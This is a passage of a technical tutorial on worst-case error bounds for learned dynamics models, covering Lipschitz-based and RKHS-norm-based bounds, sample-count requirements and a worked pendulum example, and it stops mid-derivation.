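# Regularity assumptions behind worst-case error bounds for learned dynamics models

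## What a worst-case model error bound says

Engineers who want to control a machine often lack trustworthy equations for it, so they fit a model to measurements. The real dynamics, which they know only through those measurements, are the plant, f. The fitted function, often a neural network, is the learned model, g. Software can prove facts about g, because g is a formula with known coefficients. Whether the same facts hold for f depends on how far apart the two functions can lie, including at states that nobody measured. A worst-case error bound is a number ε such that

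‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in D,

where the domain D is a bounded set of states and inputs. Data alone never yield such a number. Every method adds an assumption about the plant, a premise, and the premise usually concerns smoothness.

Even excellent verification of a learned model does not close the gap between the model and the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool that computes reachable sets, which contain every state a model can reach from an uncertain start. The tool handles a 72-dimensional model of six coupled quadrotors in about a fifth of a second. However, the planner's "guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics", and the paper leaves model error to an add-on such as conformal prediction. Conformal prediction is a statistical calibration method whose coverage applies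 to new cases that resemble the calibration data, so its guarantee is weaker than a bound that holds everywhere on D.

Given the error bound ε, a proof about g also applies to f if it holds with enough margin. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) uses this to prove stability. The method searches for a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is positive away from the equilibrium and falls along every trajectory. An automated solver checks that V falls along trajectories of g at a rate of at least β. Replacing g with f changes that rate by at most Mε, where M is an upper bound on the size of V's gradient, so V also falls along trajectories of f if β exceeds Mε.

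For safety, the margin is extra space around the safe set. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) restates a known result for barrier functions, which are non-negative on the safe set and whose rate of change along the model never drops below −α times their current value. On the plant, the rate can be lower by up to Mε, where M now bounds the barrier's gradient. If the barrier's value falls to −Mε/α, its rate of change on the plant is at least zero, so it falls no further. The plant therefore stays inside a somewhat larger set than the model does, and the proof is useful only if that larger set is also free of obstacles.

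### A pendulum as the plant

Take a damped pendulum of length l = 1 metre, with angle θ and angular velocity ω. Its angular acceleration is

a(θ, ω) = −(9.81/l) sin θ − cω,

where c is a damping coefficient. Let D contain the angles from −π to π and the velocities from −2 to 2 radians per second. Suppose the engineer does not know the formula, but can put the pendulum in any state in D and read off the acceleration, exactly unless a result calls for noise. The reader does know the formula and can check any bound against it.

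Dynamics can be described by a vector field or a one-step map. A vector field gives the rate at which the state changes, here the pair (ω, a). The first entry needs no learning, since the rate of change of the angle is the angular velocity by definition. A one-step map gives the state a fixed time later. From rest at θ = π/2, a step of 0.01 seconds takes (1.5708, 0) to about (1.5703, −0.0981). A neural ODE is a learned vector field in which a neural network is the right-hand side of a differential equation, and a numerical solver integrates the equation to make predictions. Errors in the vector field and the one-step map have different units, so an error bound ε for one does not directly apply to the other.

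One-step errors also compound. *SAD-Flower* (2025), a paper on planning with a learned model, bounds the distance between the true and predicted trajectories using the one-step error bound ε and a limit L_g on the factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states. If the true and predicted states are d apart, they are at most ε + L_g·d apart after one more step. If both trajectories start at the same state, they are at most ε(1 + L_g + … + L_g^(k−1)) apart after k steps. With ε = 0.01 and L_g = 1.1, the bound after twenty steps is about 0.57.

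That argument holds only if the true trajectory stays in D. An undamped pendulum released from rest at more than about 37 degrees swings through the bottom faster than 2 radians per second, which takes it outside D, where ε no longer applies.

Two quantities describe how good the data are. The sample error e is the largest distance between f and g at the sampled points. The training loss is usually an average, so it can be small even when one bad point among thousands makes e large. The fill distance h is the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest sample. An even grid of 64 angles by 41 velocities, edges included, has 2,624 samples and a fill distance of about 0.07. Halving h takes roughly four times as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

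The number of samples is a poor substitute for h. In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a six-state vehicle model to test a baseline that fits a single error limit to all observations and applies it everywhere. For plans that left the observed region, the baseline's predicted tubes contained 42 per cent of the true trajectories with 25 observations and 4.5 per cent with 400. The extra observations lay in the same corridor as the old ones, so they tightened the tubes without adding data closer to where the vehicle was going.

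### Lipschitz constants, kernels and norms

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function's output changes: ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in D. Any larger number also qualifies. For a differentiable function with one output on a convex domain, the smallest valid L is the largest length of the gradient. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes this standard lemma in its survey. The slope of sin θ never exceeds 1, so sin θ has constant 1 and 9.81 sin θ has constant 9.81. The full pendulum acceleration has constant √(9.81² + c²), or about 9.82 if c is 0.5. Some plants have no finite constant. For example, dry friction in the pivot reverses direction when ω changes sign, so the acceleration jumps at ω = 0 and no finite L satisfies the inequality.

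The constant is L_f for the plant, L_g for the model and L_(f−g) for their difference, and L_(f−g) is at most L_f + L_g. Using a single L also mixes radians with radians per second. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate constant for each output-input pair. For the pendulum acceleration, these would be 9.81 for the angle and c for the velocity.

The other common premise uses a kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how strongly a function's values at those inputs are related. The squared-exponential kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), where the user picks the length scale γ. For γ = 1, it equals 1 at distance zero, 0.78 at distance 0.5 and 0.02 at distance 2. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) defines a kernel more generally as a symmetric function whose matrix of values at any finite set of points has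 no negative eigenvalue.

Each kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of all weighted sums c₁k(·, x₁) + … + cₙk(·, xₙ) and the limits of such sums. The squared RKHS norm of a weighted sum is the total of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j. The norm is larger for rougher functions. With γ = 1, for example, any function that equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 0.5 has a norm of at least 1.06, while any function that equals 1 at the first point and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 3.01. The interpolant is the function with the smallest norm among those that pass through the samples. An RKHS norm bound B is the assumption that the plant belongs to the space and has norm at most B.

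A Gaussian process uses the same kernel in another way. It is a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, with k as the covariance. Conditioning on samples gives a posterior mean, the best guess at each point, and a posterior standard deviation. For exact samples y at points X and a prior mean of zero, these are

μ(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y and σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x),

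where K is the matrix of kernel values among the sampled points. Suppose the only sample is the value 2 at x = 0, with γ = 1 again. At x = 0.5 the mean is 1.56 and the standard deviation 0.63; at x = 2 they are 0.04 and almost exactly 1.

The posterior mean is the interpolant. The posterior standard deviation σ would still be 0.63 if the sampled value were 200, because y does not appear in its formula, so σ alone is not an error bar for any particular plant. Kanagawa and colleagues show that σ(x) is the largest error the interpolant can make at x when the unknown function has RKHS norm 1. In this role, σ is called the power function, P.

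### Three kinds of guarantee

Published results attach the word "guarantee" to three different statements, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge what has been proved.

A deterministic guarantee bounds the error by ε everywhere on D for every plant that satisfies the premise and agrees with the data. For example, Huang and colleagues prove that their tube contains the true trajectory for every model error that satisfies the supplied Lipschitz constants and fits the observations to within a stated noise limit. This guarantee has no failure probability, but it no longer applies if the constants are wrong.

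When measurement noise is random, an error bound can hold with a given probability even though the plant is fixed. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews such bounds for algorithms that tune a machine while avoiding unsafe settings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plant stays within βσ(x) of the posterior mean at every x and at every stage of the experiment. This probability is over the noise, so it describes how often the band would contain this same plant if someone repeated the measurements. The factor β is the plant's RKHS norm plus a term proportional to the noise level. With exact samples, β is just the norm and the bound is no longer probabilistic. A 99 per cent guarantee still requires the correct norm, because the 1 per cent failure probability covers only the noise.

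The third kind treats the plant itself as random. In Gaussian-process regression, the user chooses a prior distribution over functions and regards the plant as one draw from it (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*). A 95 per cent band then contains 95 per cent of the plants that the prior could have produced and that agree with the data. Even if the prior is exactly right, one such plant in twenty lies outside the band, and repeating the measurements does not protect an engineer who has that plant.

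Kanagawa and colleagues note that a draw from a Gaussian process lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel with probability one whenever that space is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared-exponential kernel on D. Assuming that the function is such a draw is therefore not simply a weaker version of the RKHS premise. Both calculations use the same σ, so it is easy to quote a band under one premise and defend it under the other.

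### The network's constant and the plant's constant

A Lipschitz bound for the model can be computed from its weights. The simplest method multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. The product is a valid bound when the activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1, as ReLU and tanh do, but it is often far larger than the model's true Lipschitz constant.

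Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, get tighter bounds with a method named LipSDP. Compare the network at two inputs that differ by Δx. Let uᵢ be the resulting change in what neuron i receives, vᵢ the change in what it puts out, and Δg the change in the network's output. A slope between 0 and 1 means that vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0. Now look for non-negative weights tᵢ and a number ρ such that

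‖Δg‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ 0

for all possible changes. The sum cannot be negative, so ‖Δg‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a valid L_g. Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation for which standard solvers exist.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) uses a small network, g(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which approximates a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. The product of spectral norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2 for this network, and LipSDP lowers it to 1. With both LipSDP weights set to 1, the left-hand side of the inequality reduces to −(v₁ + v₂ − u)² + (1 − ρ)u², where u is the change in the input to both neurons and v₁ and v₂ are the changes in their outputs. This expression is never positive when ρ = 1, so the bound of 1 holds. The network's steepest slope is about 0.93.

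Pauli and colleagues chose this network to expose an error in the original paper, which offered three variants. The supposedly most accurate one, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints that couple pairs of neurons, and these constraints do not hold in general. On the cosine network, this variant allows any ρ above zero, which would make the function practically flat. LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one weight per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, which uses one per layer, remain valid. Two years later, Zhou and colleagues say they computed their model's constant with "LipSDP-network". If they mean the coupled variant, their figure may still be large enough, but the method does not prove it. Rerunning the computation with LipSDP-Neuron would settle the matter.

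Computation time limits the choice of method. Fazlyab and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to run LipSDP-Neuron on a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 units. They needed about as long for a 500-layer network with 50,000 neurons, which they split into five-layer pieces. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes such methods as far less scalable than multiplying norms. For ReLU networks on a bounded domain, Luo and colleagues also list LipMIP, an integer-programming method that is exact in certain norms but requires even more computation. They warn that estimates from sampled gradients are not certified bounds, however close they are.

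None of these tools can bound L_f, because they work from a network's weights and the plant has none. Zhou and colleagues state the plant's constant as an assumption: "We assume the Lipschitz constant L is known." Huang and colleagues likewise require a bound on the model error from a source other than the observed transitions. *SAD-Flower* is less careful. It lists LipSDP among the techniques for obtaining the model's Lipschitz constant and the model error bound, but LipSDP can supply only the Lipschitz constant.

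Suppose the engineer's network fits every pendulum sample perfectly and LipSDP returns L_g = 10. If the real pendulum has a stiff rubber stop that acts only in a narrow gap between two sampled angles, its acceleration may change at a rate of 1,000 per radian in that gap, but L_g will still be 10.

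## Computing the bound from a Lipschitz constant

Suppose that an engineer does have a valid L_f, for instance from the physics of the machine. The step from there to an error bound is short. Take any point x in D and let xᵢ be its nearest sample, which lies at most h away. The error at x is a sum of three differences:

f(x) − g(x) = [f(x) − f(xᵢ)] + [f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)] + [g(xᵢ) − g(x)].

The plant changes by at most L_f·h between xᵢ and x, which limits the first bracket. The second bracket is the error at a sample, so it is at most e. The third is at most L_g·h, for the same reason as the first. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths (the triangle inequality), so

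ε = e + (L_f + L_g)h.

Zhou and colleagues use this formula to set the margin in their Lyapunov test. They compute e over both the training and test data, which is valid because the derivation requires only a measurement of f at each xᵢ. Held-out points can therefore also reduce h.

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to vehicle platoons, drone formations and microgrids, with samples on a rectangular grid. The point in a grid cell farthest from the samples at its corners is the centre, half a diagonal away, so half the cell's diagonal replaces h.

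Adding L_f to L_g is pessimistic. It allows for a plant that rises at its steepest exactly where the model falls at its steepest, whereas a good model rises and falls with the plant. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, therefore treat f − g as a single function. It is at most e at xᵢ and changes by at most L_(f−g)·h on the way to x, which gives

ε = e + L_(f−g)h.

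In their one-dimensional illustration, a linear model approximates a plant on the interval from −1 to 2. The fill distance is 0.3633, the sample error is 0.1161 and the Lipschitz constant of the difference is 0.1919. The bound is 0.1161 + 0.1919 × 0.3633, which gives 0.1859 when computed with unrounded inputs. Sample error makes up more than three-fifths of the bound, and more samples cannot bring ε below 0.1161 unless the engineer also changes the model.

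The sharper formula relies on L_(f−g), the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the plant and the model, so the engineer has to establish a new constant after each training run. L_f depends only on the plant and stays valid when the network is retrained.

Knuth and colleagues also use the bound to choose D, to keep trajectories from leaving it. Their D is a union of balls of radius r around samples, and their f is a one-step map, so ε and r have the same units. If the planner keeps each predicted state at least ε inside the edge of D, the true state stays in D as well. The planner has room to do this only if r exceeds ε. Since h is at most r, it is enough that e + L_(f−g)r < r, or r > e/(1 − L_(f−g)). Such an r exists only when L_(f−g) is below 1. At 1 or above, larger balls can raise the error bound as fast as they add room, and the algorithm returns failure.

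Both formulas add the largest sample error to the largest gap, even if the two occur at opposite ends of D. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2024) avoids this without any new assumption. It divides D into small cells. For each sample in a cell, or each of the nearest samples if the cell is empty, it adds the sample's error to (L_f + L_g) times the sample's distance from the cell's farthest corner. The smallest of these sums is a bound for the cell, and ε is the largest bound over all cells.

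Their experiments also show how much L_g matters. On a simulated two-link robot arm, ordinary networks had an average Lipschitz bound of 15.18, and networks with a built-in cap had 2.55. Both kinds had the same mean squared test error, 0.00268, but ε was 4.11 for the ordinary networks and 0.83 for the capped ones. Test error is therefore a poor guide to how tight a model's error bound will be. Both values of ε are slightly too low, because Wei and colleagues estimate the rates of change by numerical differentiation, and the cell-by-cell procedure omits the constant their theorem adds for the error in those estimates.

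### The tightest bound the samples allow

So far only one sample at a time has limited the plant's value at x. In fact every sample does. If the plant has one output and Lipschitz constant L, then f(x) lies within L‖x − xᵢ‖ of yᵢ for every i, where yᵢ is the measured value at xᵢ. Taking all these limits together gives an upper and a lower envelope:

u(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖) and l(x) = maxᵢ (yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖),

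with l(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(x). A plant with several outputs gets one pair of envelopes for each.

No narrower interval is valid if the samples are compatible with L, meaning that no two values differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. Each function yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖ has Lipschitz constant L, so their minimum, the upper envelope u, does too. The upper envelope also passes through the samples, because at xⱼ the term with i = j equals yⱼ and compatibility keeps the other terms at or above yⱼ. It is therefore a possible plant, and by a symmetric argument so is the lower envelope. An interval based only on these samples and L must therefore include both.

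Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, proved the corresponding result for noisy measurements. If every measurement lies within δ of the truth, the upper envelope uses yᵢ + δ in place of yᵢ, and the lower envelope uses yᵢ − δ. They assume the plant has a continuous gradient of length at most L. The envelopes have kinks, so they are not in this class, but functions in the class come arbitrarily close to them, so the interval between the envelopes cannot be narrowed.

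The method goes by several names. Milanese and Novara call it set membership identification. It is called Lipschitz interpolation in approximation theory, where Beliakov's *Interpolation of Lipschitz functions* (2005) develops an efficient algorithm for computing the midpoint between the envelopes. Calliess (2014), in *Conservative decision-making and inference in uncertain dynamical systems*, coined the term "kinky inference", after the kinks that the minima and maxima leave in the prediction. Calliess also allows for known upper and lower limits on the plant's values and proves that the interval is still the narrowest valid one. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, treat the three names as synonyms.

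With the envelopes in hand, the exact worst-case error of any fitted model g at x is the distance to the farther envelope:

max{u(x) − g(x), g(x) − l(x)} = ½(u(x) − l(x)) + |g(x) − m(x)|,

where m(x) is the midpoint between them. The first term depends only on the samples and the premise. The second is the price of using g instead of the midpoint, which, as Milanese and Novara prove, has the smallest guaranteed error of all estimates. That price is limited. A network that fits the samples exactly and has L_g no larger than L_f lies between the envelopes itself, so its worst-case error at any point is at most twice the midpoint's. An engineer who needs a smooth model can usually keep the network.

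For the pendulum with ω = 0 and L = 10, suppose samples at θ = 0 and θ = 0.5 give accelerations of 0 and −4.703. At the midpoint, θ = 0.25, the upper envelope is −4.703 + 2.5 = −2.203 and the lower envelope is 0 − 2.5 = −2.5. The true value is −2.427. A network that predicts −2.40 there is wrong by at most 0.197, whereas (L_f + L_g)h, with both constants at 10 and h = 0.25, would allow an error of 5. The envelopes are close together because the acceleration changes between the two samples almost as fast as L permits, which leaves little room for other values in between.

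Two samples taken a quarter of a radian on either side of θ = π/2 both have the value −9.505. Halfway between them, the upper envelope is 2.5 above that value and the lower envelope is 2.5 below it. The interval is about 17 times as wide as before, although the spacing and the constant are the same. In flat regions, the Lipschitz assumption and the samples still allow the function to rise and fall back between sample points.

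Evaluating the envelopes at one point takes a pass through all the samples. The software in Beliakov's *Programming library liblip for multivariate scattered data interpolation* (2005) can reduce the time to roughly the logarithm of the sample count after a preparatory step, which is practical for up to four variables. Calliess notes that a subset of the samples, such as the nearest few, also gives a valid interval, though a wider one. To get ε for all of D, the engineer still has to find the largest error over all x. One safe way is to evaluate the error on a mesh with fill distance h′ and add (L_f + L_g)h′ to the largest value found. The mesh can be far finer than the sample grid because refining it takes computing time but no new experiments.

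### How many samples the bound requires

Suppose the engineer wants an error of at most ε = 0.1 over the whole pendulum domain, which is just under 1 per cent of the largest acceleration there, and the model fits the samples exactly, so e = 0. With L_f = L_g = 10, h must be at most 0.1/20 = 0.005. If each sample is at the centre of a grid cell, the cells can be about 0.0071 wide. The grid then needs 889 angles by 566 velocities, or 503,174 samples. If the difference f − g has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, h can be 0.2, and a grid of 23 by 15, or 345 samples, is enough.

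Arranging the samples better than in a grid would not reduce their number much. Each sample covers a disc of area πh², and D has area 8π, so any arrangement needs at least 8/h² samples, which is 320,000 in the first case and 200 in the second.

A better estimate, the midpoint between the envelopes, helps somewhat more. Its worst-case error is at most L_f·h, without L_g, so h can be 0.01 and the count falls to 125,935. Beliakov's manual gives this product of the Lipschitz constant and the fill distance as the best possible error bound, and no estimate can improve on it for every plant. If all the measurements returned the same value, the envelopes would lie L_f·h above and below that value at the point farthest from the samples, so any estimate there could be wrong by at least L_f·h.

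In d dimensions, a cubic cell whose half-diagonal is h has sides of length 2h/√d. A cube-shaped domain of side W therefore needs about

(W√d / 2h)^d, with h = (ε − e)/L,

samples, where L is L_f + L_g or L_(f−g), depending on the formula. The number of dimensions is in the exponent, which is the curse of dimension. The following counts are for W = 4, ε = 0.1 and e = 0.

| Dimensions of D | Samples with L_f + L_g = 20 | Samples with L_(f−g) = 0.5 |
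|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 10 |
| 2 | 320,356 | 225 |
| 3 | 333 million | 5,832 |
| 4 | 410 billion | 160,000 |
| 6 | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | 244 million |

At 100 measurements a second, collecting the samples in the last row would take 280 million years for one column and four weeks for the other. Even the four-week figure assumes that the engineer can place the machine in any state at will. The volume argument again shows that the grid is not the main reason so many samples are needed. With the smaller constant, any arrangement in six dimensions needs at least about 12 million samples. Control inputs count as dimensions too, so a machine with four state variables and two motors already has six dimensions.

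One way to keep the grid small is to learn the system in parts. In the platoons that Zhou, Wu and colleagues study, each vehicle's next state depends only on its own state, its neighbours' states and a local disturbance, so each vehicle needs a grid over only those few variables, however long the platoon is. This also assumes that the list of neighbours is complete. If a vehicle reacts to another vehicle that is not on its list, the grid misses that dependence.

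### Stronger premises, fewer samples

The plants that force these large counts are unusual. Milanese and Novara show that each envelope has a slope of exactly L almost everywhere, so the acceleration of a pendulum that followed one would zigzag at that slope between the samples. Ruling out such plants requires further knowledge of the system.

**Local constants.** The pendulum's acceleration changes quickly with θ near the hanging position and very little when the rod is horizontal. For such cases, Beliakov's manual uses a function M(x) that limits the plant's slope near each x. The permitted change between xᵢ and x is then the smallest integral of M along any path that joins them, which replaces L‖x − xᵢ‖ in both envelopes. For the pendulum, M(x)² = (9.81 cos θ)² + c². In two dimensions the required density of samples is proportional to M², and the average of M² over D is about half its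 maximum, so a suitably uneven grid needs about half as many samples. The bound now assumes that M is correct throughout D. A rubber stop in a region where M is small makes the bound false, even if the plant is no steeper there than the global constant allows.

Milanese and Novara suggest a simpler way to get local constants. They take any approximate model f_a, assume a Lipschitz constant for the residual f − f_a, compute the residual's envelopes and add their midpoint back to f_a. The plant's slope at each point then lies within that constant of the slope of f_a, so f_a supplies the map of local slopes. Suppose the engineer knows the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity, and takes f_a = −9.81 sin θ, which leaves friction as the residual. If the slope of the friction term never exceeds 0.5, the corrected model fits every sample exactly and has a worst-case error of 0.5h. This is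 one way to reach ε = 0.1 with 345 samples. The bound now depends on the assumption that 0.5 limits the slope of all the physics that f_a leaves out.

**Per-coordinate constants.** With the pendulum's separate constants for angle and velocity, 9.81 and c, the grid can be much coarser in velocity than in angle. If c = 0.5 and each coordinate gets half of the allowed error, the cells are about 0.0102 radians by 0.2 radians per second. A grid of 617 angles by 20 velocities, or 12,340 samples, then suffices for the midpoint estimate, about a tenth of the 125,935 samples needed with a single constant of 10. Milanese and Novara get a similar effect by rescaling each coordinate according to the largest partial derivative of a preliminary model. The engineer now has to vouch for one constant per coordinate, and the small constants need as much scrutiny as the large ones because the grid is coarse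 in those directions.

**Jacobian bounds.** The Jacobian is the matrix of all partial derivatives, each of which can often be bounded above and below. These bounds can include the sign of a slope, which a Lipschitz constant ignores. Within half a radian of the hanging position, the derivative of the acceleration with respect to the angle lies between −9.81 and −8.61. Subtracting a line with the middle slope, −9.21, leaves a function whose Lipschitz constant in the angle is 0.60. Over the whole circle, the derivative ranges from −9.81 to 9.81, so subtracting a line doesn't reduce the constant. Knowing only the sign can still help, and Beliakov's library tightens the envelopes when told that a function only rises, or only falls, in a given coordinate. Each range must hold at every point of the region, so an assumption of pure damping would fail if a motor briefly pushed with the motion instead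 of against it.

**Hölder continuity.** This refinement goes in the opposite direction and covers plants for which no finite Lipschitz constant exists. The flow through an orifice, for example, grows as the square root of the pressure difference, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. A function is Hölder continuous with exponent α, between 0 and 1, if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖^α.

The case α = 1 is the Lipschitz condition. If the model satisfies the same kind of condition with constant L_g, the same steps as in the derivation at the start of this section give ε = e + (L_f + L_g)h^α. Calliess (2017), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, proves a bound of this form for the midpoint estimate, with additional terms for noise.

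The wider Hölder class requires more samples for the same error. With a constant of 1 and α = ½, a midpoint error of 0.1 requires h = 0.01, compared with h = 0.1 for a Lipschitz function with the same constant. In two dimensions, the Hölder function therefore needs 100 times as many samples. The engineer must also know the exponent. *Convergence guarantees for adaptive model predictive control with kinky inference* (2023), for instance, assumes that both the constant and the exponent are known. A Hölder function can be infinitely steep at a point but cannot jump, so the class still excludes dry friction.

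**Second derivatives.** A limit on curvature improves the rate itself. Start in one dimension, with two neighbouring samples a and b that are 2h apart, and let r = f − g. If the second derivative of r never exceeds M in size, then between a and b the function r departs from the straight line through its two end values by at most

½M(x − a)(b − x) ≤ ½Mh².

The line itself stays within e of zero, since both of its end values do. Therefore

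ε = e + ½Mh².

On a rectangular grid with samples on the edges of D, the same argument works one coordinate at a time. The formula has the same form, where h is half the cell's diagonal and M bounds the second derivative in each coordinate direction. The samples must surround the point, because beyond the outermost sample r can follow a straight line of any slope with zero second derivative.

For the pendulum, M is 9.81 if the model interpolates between the corners of each cell. Then h can be 0.14, and a grid of 33 by 21, or 693 samples, achieves ε = 0.1. If the engineer also knows that friction is exactly proportional to velocity, the second derivative in ω is zero, so two velocities are enough and 24 angles bring the total to 48 samples. On the six-dimensional cube, replacing a Lipschitz constant of 10 with a second-derivative limit of 10 lowers the count for such interpolating estimates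 from about 10¹⁶ to about two billion, still far more than most laboratories could collect.

When g is a network, M must bound the combined curvature of the plant and the network. The network's contribution can be computed. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds on the second and third derivatives of a class of networks and uses them to speed up a verifier that repeatedly splits the state space into smaller boxes. The computation this verifier needs also grows rapidly with the state dimension, so high dimension makes it harder to prove properties of the model as well as to collect data. No finite M exists for ReLU networks, because their slope jumps at every kink.

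The plant's share must again be assumed, and the assumption is stronger than the one for L_f. Beliakov warns against choosing an interpolation method for its h² rate alone, since the factor multiplying h² depends on derivatives "which are unknown to us" and can be arbitrarily large. For example, at the angle where the pendulum first touches the rubber stop, the slope of the acceleration jumps from about 10 to about 1,000 per radian, so no value of M covers that plant, although a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 does.

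## Computing the bound from an RKHS norm

For a smooth kernel, an RKHS norm bound B limits the plant's slope, curvature and all higher derivatives, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits only the slope. An engineer who can justify a value of B therefore needs far fewer samples. The calculation uses the kernel matrix K, the measured values y and B.

### Deriving the bound from exact samples

Take a plant with one output and measurements without noise. The derivation needs an inner product. For two weighted sums of kernels, u = Σ aᵢk(·, xᵢ) and v = Σ bⱼk(·, zⱼ), it is

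⟨u, v⟩ = Σ aᵢbⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs i, j. The squared norm of u is ⟨u, u⟩. If v is the single kernel k(·, x), the sum reduces to Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, x), which is u(x). The value of any function in the space at x is therefore its inner product with k(·, x). This is the "reproducing" property in the name of the space. It follows that a function that is zero at every sample has inner product zero with every weighted sum of the kernels centred on the samples.

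Let s be the interpolant and d = f − s its error. The error is zero at the samples, and s is a weighted sum of the kernels centred there, so ⟨d, s⟩ = 0. The squared norms then add up as the sides of a right-angled triangle do:

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖d‖², and so ‖d‖² ≤ B² − ‖s‖².

The remaining step turns this limit on the norm of d into a limit on its value at x. The kernel residual at x is what remains of k(·, x) after subtracting its own interpolant:

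r = k(·, x) − k(·, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x).

The residual is zero at every sample, and its value at x is P(x)², the square of the power function. The subtracted part is a weighted sum of the kernels centred on the samples, so its inner product with d is zero, and so is its inner product with r. Therefore d(x) = ⟨d, r⟩ and ‖r‖² = r(x) = P(x)². An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives

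|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) √(B² − ‖s‖²), with ‖s‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

*Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones, 2020) proves the same inequality by adding the unknown value f(x) to the data as a sample. This raises the interpolant's squared norm by (f(x) − s(x))²/P(x)², and the total cannot exceed B². A large difference between f(x) and s(x) therefore adds a lot to the squared norm, especially where P(x) is small.

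As an example, if the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²) and the only sample is the value 0.6 at x = 0, the kernel value between x = 0 and x = 1 is e⁻¹ = 0.368, so the interpolant predicts 0.6 × 0.368 = 0.221 at x = 1. The interpolant's squared norm is 0.36, and the power function at x = 1 is √(1 − e⁻²) = 0.930. If B = 1, the error there is at most 0.930 × √(1 − 0.36) = 0.744. If B = 2, it is at most 0.930 × √(4 − 0.36) = 1.774. Doubling B multiplies the bound by 2.4 because the sample accounts for 0.36 of B² in both cases, which is a larger share of 1 than of 4.

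The error bound also depends on the measured value. For B = 1, the error could have been as large as 0.930 after a reading of 0, but would have been zero after a reading of 1, because exp(−x²) is the only function with norm at most 1 that equals 1 at x = 0. A reading above 1 would have contradicted B = 1.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives both this bound and a simpler one, P(x)B, which is never smaller. The simpler bound depends only on where the samples are, so an engineer can use it to plan measurements before taking any.

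### Plants that reach the bound

No smaller bound is valid for the same samples and the same B. To see this, add a multiple of the kernel residual to the interpolant:

f± = s ± (√(B² − ‖s‖²) / P(x)) r.

Both functions pass through all the samples, because r is zero there. Since s and r are orthogonal, the squared norm of each function is ‖s‖² + (B² − ‖s‖²) = B². At x, one function lies P(x)√(B² − ‖s‖²) above the interpolant and the other lies the same distance below it. Either could be the plant, so a valid interval must include both values.

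In the worked example with B = 1, the two functions are approximately

f₊(z) = 0.284 exp(−z²) + 0.860 exp(−(z − 1)²) and
f₋(z) = 0.917 exp(−z²) − 0.860 exp(−(z − 1)²).

Both equal 0.6 at z = 0. At z = 1 the first is 0.965 and the second is −0.523. Neither has a kink or a jump, unlike the zigzag plants that reach the Lipschitz envelopes. The plant that attains the limit at one x generally does not attain it at other x, since r depends on x.

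Maddalena and colleagues prove that further exact samples never widen the interval at any point. Each new sample removes some functions from the set of possible plants without adding any.

### From the interpolant to another model

The engineer's model g is often a neural network and not the interpolant. The triangle inequality covers this case:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ P(x) √(B² − ‖s‖²) + |s(x) − g(x)|.

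Computing the second term requires no new assumption, because s and g are both known formulas. In the worked example with B = 1, a network that predicts 0.3 at x = 1 has an error there of at most 0.744 + 0.079 = 0.823. This is the smallest valid bound, since either f₊ or f₋ lies that far from the prediction. As with the Lipschitz envelopes, the second term is the amount the bound grows when the prediction differs from the midpoint, and retraining the network changes only that term.

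A fine mesh with an allowance for the gaps again gives a single ε for all of D, and the norm bound supplies the plant's share of that allowance. By the reproducing property, f(x) − f(x′) is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − k(·, x′), so

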